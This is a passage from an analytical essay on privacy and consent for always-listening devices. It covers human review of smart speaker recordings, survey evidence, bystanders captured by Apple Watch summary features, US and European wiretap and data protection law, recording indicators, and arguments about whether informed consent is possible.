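The towel example also shows a weakness in the account. The woman would probably still be mortified, and a couple who learned that a stranger had heard them in bed would take little comfort in his not knowing their names. If their privacy is intact, it is hard to explain why they are upset. It seems more likely that privacy also covers being observed, even by someone who can't identify the people he hears.

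Müller defends the opposite view in *Would you mind being watched by machines?*, an older paper on data mining that was reposted in 2025. He argues that a machine that understands the personal data it analyses breaches privacy, just as a human reader would. If the machine does not understand the data, a person has to complete the analysis, and that person breaches privacy instead.

The second half of the dilemma fits smart speakers quite well. Their software mistakes other phrases for the wake word, so companies pay people to listen to the mistakes. But it does not fit every recording, because a speaker can set a timer without anyone checking the result, and most clips never reach a person. For those clips, Elliott and Soifer can say that the owner faced a risk that never came about.

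The first half is harder for Elliott and Soifer to defend. Unlike a cat, a continuous-capture pendant can write a summary of a quarrel, which may record who was upset and why. They could reply that attaching meaning, in their sense, includes reacting to what one observes, and that a program that writes "they argued about money" does not think less of the couple. The disagreement is then about whether privacy protects people from being judged or from being known. Someone who minds being known has reason to object to the summary even if nobody opens it.

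There is also a practical case for machines. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that computers do not get curious and that nobody can bribe them. The Amazon reviewers who shared amusing clips in a chat room lend his point some support. In 2013 Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* answered that European data protection law does not distinguish between human and machine access, because it assumes that a person is ultimately in charge of any processing. This seems right about smart speakers, since the company, rather than the software, can decide to play a stored clip to a contractor.

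Ordinary people do not treat software as harmless either. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), participants saw what an AI had inferred about them from the data on their phones. They were somewhat or very comfortable 66% of the time when the inference was accurate, but only 27% of the time when it was extremely inaccurate. The drop suggests that people care how a machine describes them, although they may mainly fear what someone could do with a false description.

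### What surveys and experiments have found

The best evidence for a distinct aversion to human listeners predates the press reports. In Malkin's February 2019 survey, device owners rejected quality checks by a human for about twice as many of their recordings as they did checks by a program. They were not reacting to a recent discovery or to being lied to by a company.

*When Being Human Backfires* (Mikhailova and Söderlund, 2025) reports two experiments with 378 people in total. Participants saw human service agents as more invasive of privacy than AI agents and connected devices, and lost more trust in the company behind them. The difference arose partly because participants attributed more of a mind to the humans. Elliott and Soifer's example of the cat would lead one to expect this result, which shows that people distinguish between humans and machines, whether or not they are right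 to.

However, some research suggests that people do not always distinguish between a program and a person. Calo's *People Can Be So Fake* cites many studies in which people responded to human-like voices and faces on a screen much as they respond to each other, often without realising it. A survey that asks people to compare a program with a person makes them think about the difference, so their two answers may differ more than their feelings do while they are talking to Alexa.

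Lutz and Newlands surveyed British smart speaker users in late October 2019, about three months after the reports on Google and Apple. They recruited 367 people through the research recruitment website Prolific and analysed answers from the 336 who used an Amazon Echo or a Google Home. Participants rated their concern about seven kinds of privacy risk from 1 (none) to 5 (very high). The single item that worried them most was Amazon or Google contractors "listening to my private conversations", which averaged 3.44 among Echo users and 3.11 among Google Home users. They worried least about other members of the household, at 1.69 and 1.78.

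The low scores for household members are evidence against a general aversion to human listeners. People seem to mind strangers, as contextual integrity would predict, since families have few norms about what they may hear from each other. Household members have also usually heard the conversation already. Among Echo users, outside app developers and contractors both scored 3.14 overall, although a developer can receive data from a speaker without listening to anything. So people seem to react to the recipient being outside the expected relationship as well as to the recipient being human.

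An average of 3.44 is about midway between "moderate" and "high" concern. That is much milder than outrage, but the survey asked about a general risk and did not tell respondents that a contractor had heard their own recordings.

There is less evidence about surprise. Manikonda, Deotale and Kambhampati (2017), in *What's up with Privacy?*, asked 51 American students to rate their privacy concerns, told them that their speakers were always listening, and asked again. Ten had not known this, and about half of those ten became more concerned, some moving from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 5 on a five-point scale. The participants were science and engineering students, nearly all men under 21, and a change in about five of them is weak evidence. They may also have raised their scores because the question implied that they should. Still, this is one of the few studies that measured the same people's concern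 before and after they learned an unwelcome fact about a device they used.

#### Telling people in advance

Brown (2023, *Beyond Privacy Concerns*) tested how people respond when a company tells them in advance that it uses human reviewers. He asked 499 American users of voice assistants to imagine that they had just bought a smart speaker, then showed them product pages and extracts from a privacy policy. One group read Amazon's actual statement about human reviewers, another read vague terms such as "product development", and a small control group saw neither. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

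| Average answer, 1 to 7 | Policy named human reviewers (223 people) | Policy was vague (227) | No mention (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy concern | 5.35 | 5.09 | 4.68 |
| Perceived risk | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.32 |
| Willingness to share voice data | 3.63 | 3.93 | 4.30 |
| Belief in the company's goodwill and honesty | 4.07 | 3.95 | 4.43 |

People who read about the reviewers were more worried and less willing to share their recordings, but the effects were small. The type of policy accounted for less than 2% of the variation in any of these answers. The control group also saw no company name or highlighted passages, so the fairest comparison is between the first two columns. Based on the averages and spreads Brown published, only the difference in perceived risk between those two groups is clearly larger than chance would produce. The differences in concern and willingness fall just short.

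One reason may be that few participants were surprised. People who had read the vague policy rated human involvement in training the software at 4.21 on average, close to the middle of the scale. Brown used wording that Amazon published in 2021, so his participants had had about two years or more to hear that humans listen. Also, people who read a policy for an imaginary speaker have less to be upset about than people who learn that a stranger may have heard them recently.

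Brown's last row is the most useful for judging the broken-promise explanation. People thought the company no less honest when it named the reviewers than when it used vague words. If candour does so little damage to trust, the loss of trust after an exposure probably has more to do with concealment than with the practice. Brown likewise argued that consumers who find out from an outside source may doubt the company's honesty, but no group in his study found out that way.

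Other kinds of explanation can reassure people without informing them. In *Ignorance is Bliss?*, Seymour and Such (2023) gave each British voice assistant owner one of 24 descriptions of a fictional assistant and analysed 1,290 responses. Every description covered the basic functions, and some added details about reliability, privacy, security or a mixture of these. They conclude that privacy explanations eased privacy concerns, while reliability explanations, which they call "trust" explanations, made people trust the device less.

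The second result is solid. People who read about reliability, including the fact that the assistant could record conversations by accident, were more worried that it would fail than people who read only about privacy, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The first result is weaker. People who read only about privacy rated a data breach as 0.6 to 0.7 points less likely than people who read about reliability or security problems, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who read only about the basic functions. The gap may exist because the reliability and security texts alarmed people, rather than because the privacy text reassured them.

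The privacy text also did not mention human reviewers. It explained that recordings went to the provider's servers and helped to "improve speech recognition algorithms", which is roughly what Amazon had told its customers before April 2019. The experiment therefore suggests that people are not alarmed by such a description, but it did not test how they would react to learning that humans listen.

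None of the explanations affected how much participants trusted the manufacturer to respect their wishes about data. Their trust depended more on which brand they already owned. Owners of Siri devices were more worried than owners of other brands about some privacy and security risks. Seymour and Such ask whether cautious people choose Apple or whether Apple's marketing makes its customers think more about privacy. Either way, Apple's customers probably had more reason than most to feel let down in 2019. Lutz and Newlands could not check this because their sample included only 12 HomePod users, whom they left out of the analysis.

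A direct test would randomly assign new speaker owners to be told that people may listen, in the same plain sentence, either during setup or after a month of use. If the second group were much angrier, the way people found out would matter more than the listening. If both groups were equally angry, aversion to strangers listening would be the better explanation. The company could also repeat the test with and without a privacy slogan on the box. Neither Brown nor Seymour and Such ran such a test, so the evidence for the role of late discovery remains indirect.

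### How long the backlash lasts

Some people doubt that the outrage matters much, because it may be brief and driven mostly by journalists, and there is evidence for this view. Manikonda and colleagues collected more than 31,000 online reviews of the Amazon Echo and found that complaints about privacy became noticeable around December 2016, when news spread that a court wanted Echo recordings in an Arkansas murder case. The device itself had not changed. After the exposures of 2019, many owners carried on as before. In Lutz and Newlands' survey, 51% never turned off the speaker when they were not using it, and 72% never turned it off for serious or private conversations.

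*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by Google researchers, found a similar pattern after ordinary malfunctions. Users often stopped using the assistant for the task it had failed at, but only briefly, and they rebuilt their trust with simple tasks such as playing music. They also forgave false activations fairly easily, because these did not get in their way. But these users were judging the device's mistakes, and nobody had told them that a stranger might have heard the recordings. If owners tolerate accidental recordings themselves, this suggests that their objection in 2019 was to people listening to them.

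The press chose the most striking material. Reviewers mostly heard requests for songs, but readers remember the couple in bed. That selection probably made the reaction stronger than a fair sample of clips would have. But people objected to human review before Bloomberg reported on it. Malkin's participants did so two months earlier, and in 2017 one of Manikonda's students worried that "unknown individuals could be listening to my life". People could not object to a secret practice until somebody told them about it, so the timing of the outrage is weak evidence of whether it was deserved.

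There are also signs that the concern lasted. Some buyers were still citing the Arkansas case in reviews in May 2017, five months after it made the news, and one had returned the device. Contractors were still the leading worry among Echo owners three months after the reports on Google and Apple. Brown's participants, in 2021 or later, still liked the idea of sharing their recordings somewhat less when the policy mentioned people. However, each of these findings comes from a different group at one point in time. None of the studies followed the same owners from before the exposures to a year or two afterwards, so they can't show how quickly the feeling faded.

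#### What sales and continued use can show

Lutz and Newlands' survey can't be used to estimate how many people were upset enough to stop using their smart speakers. Only 16 of the 367 respondents (4%) were former users, but participants were recruited from people listed as owning a smart speaker, so anyone who had thrown one out in August would probably not have been in the sample.

Total sales are not much better evidence of how people reacted. They combine new buyers, who may never have heard of human review, with existing owners replacing an old device, and falling prices can keep sales up even as other owners give up their speakers. An upset owner might also keep using the speaker, because after the changes Apple and Google made in 2019, someone who objected to the listening could refuse human review and keep the device.

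The same caution applies to Meta's glasses. Higher sales after the Swedish report of February 2026 would not show that the report had no effect, because sales of a new product can grow quickly and still grow more slowly than they would have without the report. Meta would have better evidence in the return rate for the weeks after the report, or in the share of owners who stopped using the AI features but kept taking photos.

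Continued use also cannot distinguish people who are content from people who have given up. Lutz and Newlands describe their respondents as pragmatic or cynical about privacy. Those who worried most about contractors were no more likely to protect themselves, once other worries had been taken into account, and those who worried more about the government reviewed and deleted their recordings less. This is odd if concern normally leads to action, but less so if people think that nothing they do will help. (The various worries overlapped a good deal, which makes it hard to separate their effects.)

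*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) describes several attitudes behind an apparent lack of concern. Some participants trusted the company, and one said that its staff seemed like "good people". Others thought their data was "one drop of water in the sea" that nobody would bother with. Still others had accepted that their privacy was already gone. All of them kept talking to their AI partners, so usage data would not distinguish these groups. Only the first group's trust is close to approval, and a report that staff were listening would damage it most easily.

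Learning more may even make resignation worse. In Zhang's 2026 thesis chapter *Coping with Perceived Surveillance*, people who knew little about online privacy showed more privacy cynicism, however closely watched they felt. Among people who knew more, cynicism rose with the feeling of being watched. If that pattern holds for smart speakers, a well-informed owner who reads about human review may conclude that objecting is pointless, and her silence would look like acceptance.

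*Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, argues that the law protects people less as they get used to being observed, including by glasses and watches, because privacy law often looks to social norms to decide when someone has gone too far. Contextual integrity has the same problem if its norms are only whatever people currently put up with. An owner who was shocked in 2019 and indifferent by 2026 has not consented to anything by getting used to it, but a court that asked what people now expect could treat her indifference as consent.

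## People who are recorded without having agreed

A bystander is someone whose speech or image a device captures but who neither owns the device nor set it up. The owner cannot consent for bystanders. When she accepts a speaker's terms, she gives up only her own protection against eavesdropping. A guest who argues with her in the kitchen has the same protection, and only he can give it up. The same goes for a flatmate, a plumber, or a neighbour whose voice carries through an open window. Parents can often consent for their own young children, who are not yet competent to do so, but not for a friend who has come over to play.

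### Speakers in other people's homes

Few hosts seem to tell guests about their smart speakers. For *Owning and Sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed ten people who lived with an Amazon Echo or a Google Home and nine who had encountered one as visitors. Nobody described telling a visitor about a speaker or hearing about one from a host, although two visitors had gone specifically to see a new one. Half of the visitors had met a speaker in an obvious place, such as beside the television. Others noticed it only when the host spoke to it. The participants were mostly students and young professionals aged 20 to 34, so we can't tell from the interviews how many hosts stay silent, but warnings are unlikely to be routine if none of the 19 participants mentioned one.

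People who live with a speaker may not have seen its terms either. Only one of the ten residents had bought the speaker they used. Three had received theirs as a gift, and six used one that a relative, partner or flatmate had put in a shared room. Five of those six considered themselves owners, although the account belonged to someone else.

One flatmate discovered the kitchen Echo when it started playing music during dinner. She objected that the buyer should have asked first, but the household turned it into a joke and she came to use the speaker herself. Another participant, a lawyer, was annoyed to find that a partner had put a Google Home in their living room. Nobody had asked the lawyer how the recordings should be handled. The lawyer did not mind software processing them but objected to "some person at the other end".

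According to Meng and colleagues, earlier studies also found that the person who brings a device home tends to hold the only account and often doesn't consult partners or flatmates, even though they expect to be asked.

### When silence counts as agreement

The lawyer also said, "implicitly I agreed to this because I have not removed it". That interpretation is too generous to the partner. Silence can express agreement if a person knows what is happening, knows that others will take silence as a yes, and can refuse without much difficulty. The lawyer knew about the speaker but could not easily remove it because it belonged to the partner.

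Refusing often has worse consequences at work. One of Meng's visitors had found a Google Home in a shared office, linked to the chief executive's account. "It was just there one day," the visitor said, and concluded that it now recorded every conversation. Staff stayed at their desks to keep their jobs, so their staying is little evidence of what they thought of the speaker.

Friends face a milder version of the same problem. The blog post *Apple is listening* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of six friends at a pub table, one of whom wears a watch that takes notes on conversations. The other five may not know whether it is on, and most people would find it very awkward to ask him to turn it off.

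Telephone calls come closer to meeting the conditions. According to the California Court of Appeal (2019), the trial court in *Smith v. LoanMe* found that a man had consented to a lender's recording "by remaining on the call" after a beep. Someone who recognises the beep can hang up and lose only the call, but many people would not recognise it. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a party to a call, and not just an outsider, can break the law by recording without the other side's consent, according to Arnold & Porter's *Say Yes to the Beep* (2021). The court did not settle whether a beep is enough.

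Using a smart speaker is better evidence of consent than sitting near one. But a flatmate who asks the kitchen Echo for music, like the Echo's owner, has agreed only to have their requests recorded.

### The Apple Watch that takes notes

In September 2026, Apple announced two features for its newest watches, the Series 12 and the Ultra 4, that routinely capture bystanders' speech. Live Rewind lets a wearer who missed something press a button twice to read the last 15 seconds of speech as text. Siri Recap listens throughout the day, or at times and places the wearer chooses, and produces short summaries of conversations. Both features are off until the wearer turns them on. The first test version came out on 3 November, and Apple had not given a public release date, according to *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026).

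Live Rewind could help someone who has to ask a colleague to repeat things three times, and Siri Recap could help someone who forgets whole meetings. But the notes also include what the colleague said.

In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026), a journalist at the technology news site 404 Media, wore a Series 12 through the Thanksgiving weekend and then took it to a cafe. He chatted with the barista, who did not know the watch was listening. About ten minutes later a summary appeared, including how the barista had got a cheaper copy of a video game. While Cox sat in a corner typing, the watch also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, down to the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. Cox had not consciously heard these details. At home, the watch had summarised his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone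 call that the partner took in another room. The partner said "Oh Jesus" on seeing the summary.

This was one person's trial of unfinished software, based on a weekend of constant listening. A wearer who let Siri Recap run only at work would not have captured the therapy session. Still, Apple says it designed the features to protect people nearby, and its safeguards did not prevent that capture.

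| Apple's safeguard | What it can do for a bystander | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries do not say who spoke | Makes it harder for a stranger to tell who said what | Names that people say aloud can appear, and a wearer usually knows whose therapy session it was |
| Siri Recap favours the conversation most audible to the wearer | Leaves out many passers-by | If the wearer is silent, the most audible conversation may be somebody else's |
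| Siri Recap omits some sensitive information | Removes details such as financial data and identity numbers | Apple's examples do not include health, and it warns that the filter can miss things |
| Live Rewind plays a chime | Alerts people nearby that the wearer has used it | Siri Recap has no such signal |
| Nobody under 18 can use either feature | Stops children from capturing each other | An adult's watch can still summarise a child |

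The second safeguard probably explains what happened in the cafe. Apple says that Siri Recap gives priority to conversations the wearer takes part in, which Cox's experience seems to contradict. But Apple also says that in a quiet room the watch will summarise a lecturer even if the wearer is only listening. Software that can do this can also summarise a barista, because in both cases the wearer says nothing while someone else talks clearly. Better tuning might reduce such captures, but a watch that ignored everyone its wearer was not talking to could not summarise lectures.

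Apple compares a Siri Recap summary to notes someone might jot down after a conversation. People often take such notes without asking, and few would call it wrong. But a note-taker can write down only what she noticed and remembered. Cox's watch saved notes on things he had not heard, said by people who had no reason to think the man typing in the corner was following their conversation. Most people in a cafe accept that strangers may overhear them, partly because strangers forget. A stored summary goes beyond what they accepted, which is the kind of mismatch that contextual integrity describes.

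### Recording laws in the United States

American recording laws fall roughly into two kinds. Under one-party consent, a person may record a conversation if one participant agrees, and that participant can be the person recording. Federal law and the laws of 35 states worked this way in 2023, according to *Accessibility is not an excuse to forgo privacy* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2023), which discusses an AI pendant. All-party consent laws, of which California's is the best known, require everyone in the conversation to agree. Some states also have different rules for phone calls and in-person conversations.

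Under one-party consent, the person who consents must be part of the conversation, so a wearer's own consent covers a chat with a barista but not the barista's chat with the next customer. The table applies the two rules to conversations like those in Cox's test, assuming that the law protects the conversation and treats a summary like a recording.

| Conversation | One-party state | All-party state |
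|---|---|---|
| The wearer talks to a barista | The wearer's own consent is enough | The barista must agree too |
| The barista talks to another customer | The barista or the customer must agree | Both must agree |
| The wearer's partner talks to a therapist | The partner or the therapist must agree | Both must agree |

Similarly, under Australian law, a person who relies on consent to use a listening device must be a party to the conversation, according to *iSpy*, a piece by the law firm MinterEllison on using an iPhone to listen in.

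Recording laws do not protect every conversation. The federal Wiretap Act covers speech when the speaker shows an expectation that nobody is intercepting it and the circumstances justify that expectation. California's section 632 covers only "confidential" conversations, which excludes those that the speakers should expect others to overhear. The California law probably does not protect someone discussing holiday plans across a counter. She has a better argument under the federal law, because she might expect people nearby to hear her but not expect a device to take notes. Both laws strongly protect a therapy session at home.

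The wearer's intention matters too. According to the law firm David P. Shapiro Law, Section 632 makes it a crime to "intentionally" eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation. A man who switched on Siri Recap for a meeting and forgot about it can say he never meant to capture his partner's therapy. That would be harder to say if he had read the first summary of it and left the feature on. A victim in California can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damage, whichever is greater.

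### Whether a summary counts as a recording

Apple says that the watch and phone process the audio in protected hardware and delete it at once, so neither the wearer nor Apple can play it back. It adds that there is nothing to hand over if anyone asks, "because no recording exists". Most wiretap laws cover more than recording, so deleting the audio may not be enough to comply with them.

Federal law defines "intercept" as the "aural or other acquisition" of a conversation's contents through a device (GovInfo). The same Act defines "contents" to include any information about the substance or meaning of what people said, which is what a summary contains. New Hampshire General Court's *570-A:1 Definitions* lists acquiring a conversation's contents and recording them as alternatives, so a device can intercept a conversation there without recording it. California's section 632 likewise covers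 anyone who eavesdrops on or records a conversation. Weinstein (2026), in *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio*, made this point on the day Apple announced the features, noting that Apple's privacy paper never used the word "legal".

Apple could have a narrower defence based on timing. Federal prosecutors have interpreted interception as acquiring a conversation while it is happening, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's archived *Definition—"Intercept"*. This defence would not cover Siri Recap, which processes speech as people talk. The case of Live Rewind is less clear, because the watch turns speech into text only after the wearer presses the button, but it can do so only because it is already holding the last 15 seconds of sound.

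The Wiretap Act also exempts hearing aids if they correct hearing to no better than normal. A deaf wearer who uses Live Rewind to follow her own conversation seems close to what the exemption is for. But a watch that picks up details its wearer never noticed goes beyond normal hearing.

The everyday meaning of "recording" also counts against Apple. *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) argues that transcription is a way of saving what people said. A summary saves less than a transcript, but it can still reveal the session's topic, which may be the most private part for the partner in Cox's test.

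Deleting the audio can leave a bystander worse off in one respect. A wearer can retrieve only text, as TechSpot reported in September, and Apple warns that a summary may misunderstand or omit things. If the watch wrongly notes that a colleague admitted to a mistake, she has no recording to prove otherwise. Wearers can also save the summary or export it to other apps, and a court could order them to hand it over. *People are transcribing your conversations without asking*, a blog post about meeting software, makes the same warning about transcripts.

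Courts have yet to apply these definitions to a watch that keeps only a summary, but regulators have started to ask about one. On 7 December, five days after his first article, Cox (2026) reported in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* that New Hampshire's Department of Justice was "actively reviewing this matter" and had been in contact with Apple. The plural in the headline overstates the response, since Illinois only invited affected consumers to file complaints and California's attorney general did not reply. The consumer group Public Citizen also raised the watch at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff.

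New Hampshire is an awkward place for Apple to face a first review because the state defines interception broadly and requires everyone's consent. According to USLegal's *New Hampshire*, intercepting a conversation without that consent is a felony punishable by one to seven years in prison, or a misdemeanour if the person intercepting it is a participant. A wearer who recorded strangers' conversations could in principle face the felony charge. Prosecuting someone for using a watch as its maker intended would be harsh, and the state's statement mentions only the technology and Apple.

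### Suits against companies that transcribe

Several people have sued AI companies over conversations in which someone else had chosen the software. *When AI Listens Too Closely* (Driscoll, 2025) describes *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, a class action brought in August 2025 by a man who did not use the transcription service Otter.ai. He alleged that it had captured what he said in meetings and used it to train its models. According to *AI Transcription Tools* (Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes, 2026), the case depends partly on whether Otter is merely a tool of the person who switched it on or a third party. If it is only a tool, its user is in much the same position as someone who brings a tape recorder, but if it is a third party, the other people in the meeting can say that an outsider listened in.

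Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, discuss three more cases:

- In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant reached a voice agent made by another company. A message told her that the call "will be recorded". She argues that this did not tell her an AI company would receive the call and use it to improve its own models.
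- In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, the complaint concerns a meeting assistant that captures sound from the user's own computer, so no visible bot joins the call. Granola offers ways to notify the others, but its customer has to turn them on. On some plans, the customer must also opt out to keep meetings from being used to improve Granola's models, and participants without an account have no such choice.
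- In *Thele v. Google*, users objected that Google had turned on its Gemini assistant in Gmail and other services by default. In July 2026 the court dismissed the complaint because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed or explained how they had been harmed. They have since amended it.

In the Granola complaint, the plaintiff also tries to avoid the federal exception for one-party consent. The exception does not apply if someone intercepts a conversation in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, and the plaintiff says Granola's alleged breaches of Californian law qualify. If the argument succeeds, one participant's consent will protect AI companies much less, even in one-party states.

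Apple is harder to sue on these theories than Granola or SoundHound. The plaintiffs rely heavily on the claim that the company used other people's conversations for its own purposes, whereas Apple says that it cannot read the summaries and uses the data only to produce them. The wearer is therefore the person who most clearly obtained the conversation. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) puts the burden of complying with state wiretap laws on owners, and *New Apple Watches have ears* suggests that Apple should cover its customers' legal costs. Apple advises wearers to "consider those around you where conversations might be private or sensitive". This is sensible, but it leaves customers to make a legal judgement that lawyers disagree about.

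### How European rules differ

European data protection law puts more of the burden on companies. The GDPR exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", which probably covers a wearer who keeps a summary of dinner with friends. It does apply to companies that provide the means for such activity. They need a legal ground for processing a guest's voice, as they do for the owner's, and consent is one of six possible grounds. Health information, which would include most therapy sessions, has stricter protection, and processing it often requires explicit consent from the person it concerns.

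In *Ryneš*, decided in 2014 under an earlier data protection law, the EU's Court of Justice held that the household exemption did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath, because this was not a purely household activity. A watch that summarises strangers' conversations in a cafe resembles that camera more than a diary, although the court was considering fixed video surveillance and might treat a watch differently.

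National criminal law can also apply to the wearer. Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code punishes people who, without authority, record words that others speak in private or use a listening device to overhear private words not meant for them. As in California, deleting the audio would not necessarily be a defence.

Apple says that Siri Recap and Live Rewind will not be available in the EU at first. It gives no reason, and the new version of Siri that both features need will not initially be available on watches there either, so the delay is not necessarily an admission that the features break European privacy law.

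### Lights, chimes and announcements

A signal that a device is recording can help bystanders only if they notice it, know what it means, and still have time to object or leave. Most signals on devices now on sale fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

*Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people don't know what the recording light on Meta's glasses means, others can't see it well in daylight, and some owners have found ways to disable it. The glasses already shut off the camera if something covered the light. In July 2026, Meta said an update to the second-generation glasses would also shut off the camera if they detected that someone had tampered with or destroyed the light. Meta also began removing Facebook Marketplace listings that offered to disable the light.

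The change makes covert filming harder for a wearer who would have paid someone to break the light. It doesn't help a bystander who sees the light but doesn't know what it means. A bystander who does know can tell that the camera is on, but not whether the wearer will share the video with Meta AI, in which case contractors may review it. The light is only for the camera, so it would not warn her if the glasses picked up her voice after mistaking something for "Hey Meta".

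Live Rewind's chime is harder to hide than a light because it plays even if the watch is on silent or the wearer has headphones on. But it sounds when the wearer presses the button, after people have spoken the words the watch will display, so they cannot choose to say something else. They can ask the wearer not to keep the text, which disappears about 30 seconds after the screen dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. The chime therefore helps friends who know what it means, but does little for someone who mistakes it for an incoming message.

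A chime would work less well for continuous capture. If Siri Recap chimed once when it started in the morning, people the wearer met in the afternoon would not have heard it. If it chimed at the start of every conversation, few people would leave it on. Meta argues that a shutter sound loud enough for people nearby to hear would be impractical on its glasses. Meta's "super-sensing" prototype would listen continuously and take a photo every few seconds. According to a Financial Times report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, executives have discussed leaving its light off, though the plans may change.

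A spoken question is the only one of these signals that invites an answer. For lawyers' meetings, Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* recommends explicit disclosures, such as a script read aloud, and a roll call in which each participant agrees. This can produce real consent, at least from people senior enough to refuse. It is impractical in a cafe, where the wearer would have to interrupt strangers to ask whether his watch may listen to them, and ask again whenever someone came in.

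A cafe could instead ban such devices, so that each visitor doesn't have to object. A ban on camera glasses would be easier to enforce than one on Siri Recap, because staff cannot tell whether a watch is listening.

People nearby also cannot refuse in advance. When Whittaker examined the features in September (*Watch what you say*, 2026), Apple had not explained how anyone could opt out of having their voice picked up by its customers' watches. An automatic opt-out would be difficult to build without making the privacy problem worse. A watch could leave out someone's voice only if it could recognise it, so that person would first have to give a voice sample to Apple or to every wearer they might meet.

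## The argument that informed consent is impossible, and the replies

Legal scholars and philosophers have argued for more than a decade that people cannot meaningfully consent to what companies do with their personal data. Most of them had websites in mind, but their arguments apply at least as well to a device that can record a private conversation by mistake. Put together, the arguments have five premises:

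1. Consent is valid only if the person understands the facts that matter.
2. No notice short enough for people to read can convey those facts.
3. When people consent, nobody knows how companies will later use the data or what they will infer from it.
4. Refusing costs too much for people to agree freely.
5. The device also captures people who never had a choice.

If all five premises are true, neither the owner of a smart speaker nor anyone else in the room can give informed consent to it. But the conclusion does not depend on all five. If consent requires understanding, either an inadequate notice or an unknowable future is enough to defeat it. An agreement that is not free is invalid however well the owner understands it. The presence of other people limits whom the owner can consent for, but does not invalidate her own consent.

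### How much a person has to understand

Few people deny that consent requires some understanding, which Faden and Beauchamp made the basis of their account of autonomous authorization, but they disagree about how much. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) counts consent to data collection as meaningful only if the person is informed, is free of coercion and undue manipulation, and can assess the costs and benefits. He does not meet this standard himself, because after more than 25 years of studying privacy, he writes, he does not know enough to decide confidently whether to use a home assistant device. He would have to talk to the company's privacy officer, question its engineers, read its contracts and check its security. In a post for TeachPrivacy, his training company, he adds that he would have to do this for thousands of organisations.

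These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can work out the total risk of owning a smart speaker, but people validly consent to many things without knowing the total risk. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed needs to know that someone will cut her open, why, and what could go badly wrong, but not the surgeon's technique. Similarly, a speaker owner needs to know that the speaker sometimes records by mistake and that a stranger may listen, but not how the wake-word detector scores sound. Most of Solove's questions concern how well the company will look after the data. Without the answers he cannot judge whether the speaker is worth the risk, but he can still know what he is permitting.

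Nissenbaum had already responded to the comparison with surgery in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011). She argues that patients are terrible at judging probabilities and can barely picture their own organs. They sign consent forms because they trust the system around them, including surgeons' long training, state certification, oversight by other doctors, and professional codes. Online, by contrast, the consent agreement has to "carry the entire weight of expectation".

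Her answer explains why a patient can reasonably sign without understanding everything, but it does not show that the patient's consent is invalid. Speaker owners could therefore also consent on a modest understanding if they had similar assurances. In 2019 they had few, since reviewers described missing guidelines and shared passwords. Even owners who knew that strangers might listen had little reason to trust that anyone was supervising those strangers properly.

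A different objection, from contract law, is that courts should not look for understanding at all. Brian Bix, a contract scholar whom Solove discusses, prefers to judge agreement by outward signs such as a click. He argues that commerce would become unpredictable if customers could escape contracts by showing that they had not really agreed. That is a practical reason to enforce a price or a delivery date, but it gives a company no reason to believe that a customer who clicked wanted a stranger to hear her.

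### Whether a short notice can say enough

Nissenbaum calls the trouble with notices the transparency paradox. If a company describes every flow of data, with all the conditions and exceptions, hardly anyone will read or understand it. If it writes a summary in the style of a nutrition label, it leaves out details that could change someone's mind, such as which business partners receive the data and what they have promised to do with it. She thinks "in all but rare instances" a company can make its text clear or its practices clear, but not both.

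The best-known evidence that people cannot read privacy policies in full is a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor. They found that the policies averaged 2,514 words and that reading them would take a person about 201 hours a year. At 250 words a minute, one policy takes about ten minutes, so the estimate implies roughly 1,200 policies a year. Policies have grown since then. Solove cites a 2018 count in which the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words, and a *New York Times* analysis in which Google's policy went from a two-minute read in 1999 to a thirty-minute read in 2018. He also cites a study of software shoppers in which only one or two in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

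The 201 hours are a strong argument against expecting people to read every policy. They are a weaker argument about a single speaker, because its buyer has far fewer than 1,200 policies to read. Buying a connected device often means accepting several documents, as the law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy has pointed out, but a determined buyer could still read them all in an evening, which is not much time for a device that may stay in the kitchen for years. The difficulty is that buyers cannot tell in advance which of the many policies they accept each year deserve that time.

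A company could solve that problem for her by showing her only the few facts that most people would want to know. Nissenbaum's main example is online advertising, where data passes through so many firms that perhaps only a handful of experts could fully explain the process. Human review is much simpler. A sentence such as "people may listen to your recordings, including ones the speaker makes by mistake" omits a good deal, but it includes what the owners in Malkin's survey objected to. Human review may therefore be one of Nissenbaum's rare instances.

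However, people may not take in a few facts even when a company picks them out. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to decide whether their child could use a learning website, then tested them from memory on six key points in its privacy policy. They treated five correct answers as proof of understanding. Of the parents who saw the policy as plain text, typically for ten seconds, 17.4% reached that mark, compared with 19.1% when the key points were highlighted. When parents also had to go through timed slides about the key points, which raised the typical reading time to 70 seconds, 41.7% passed at the first attempt and 54% after a second look and a second quiz.

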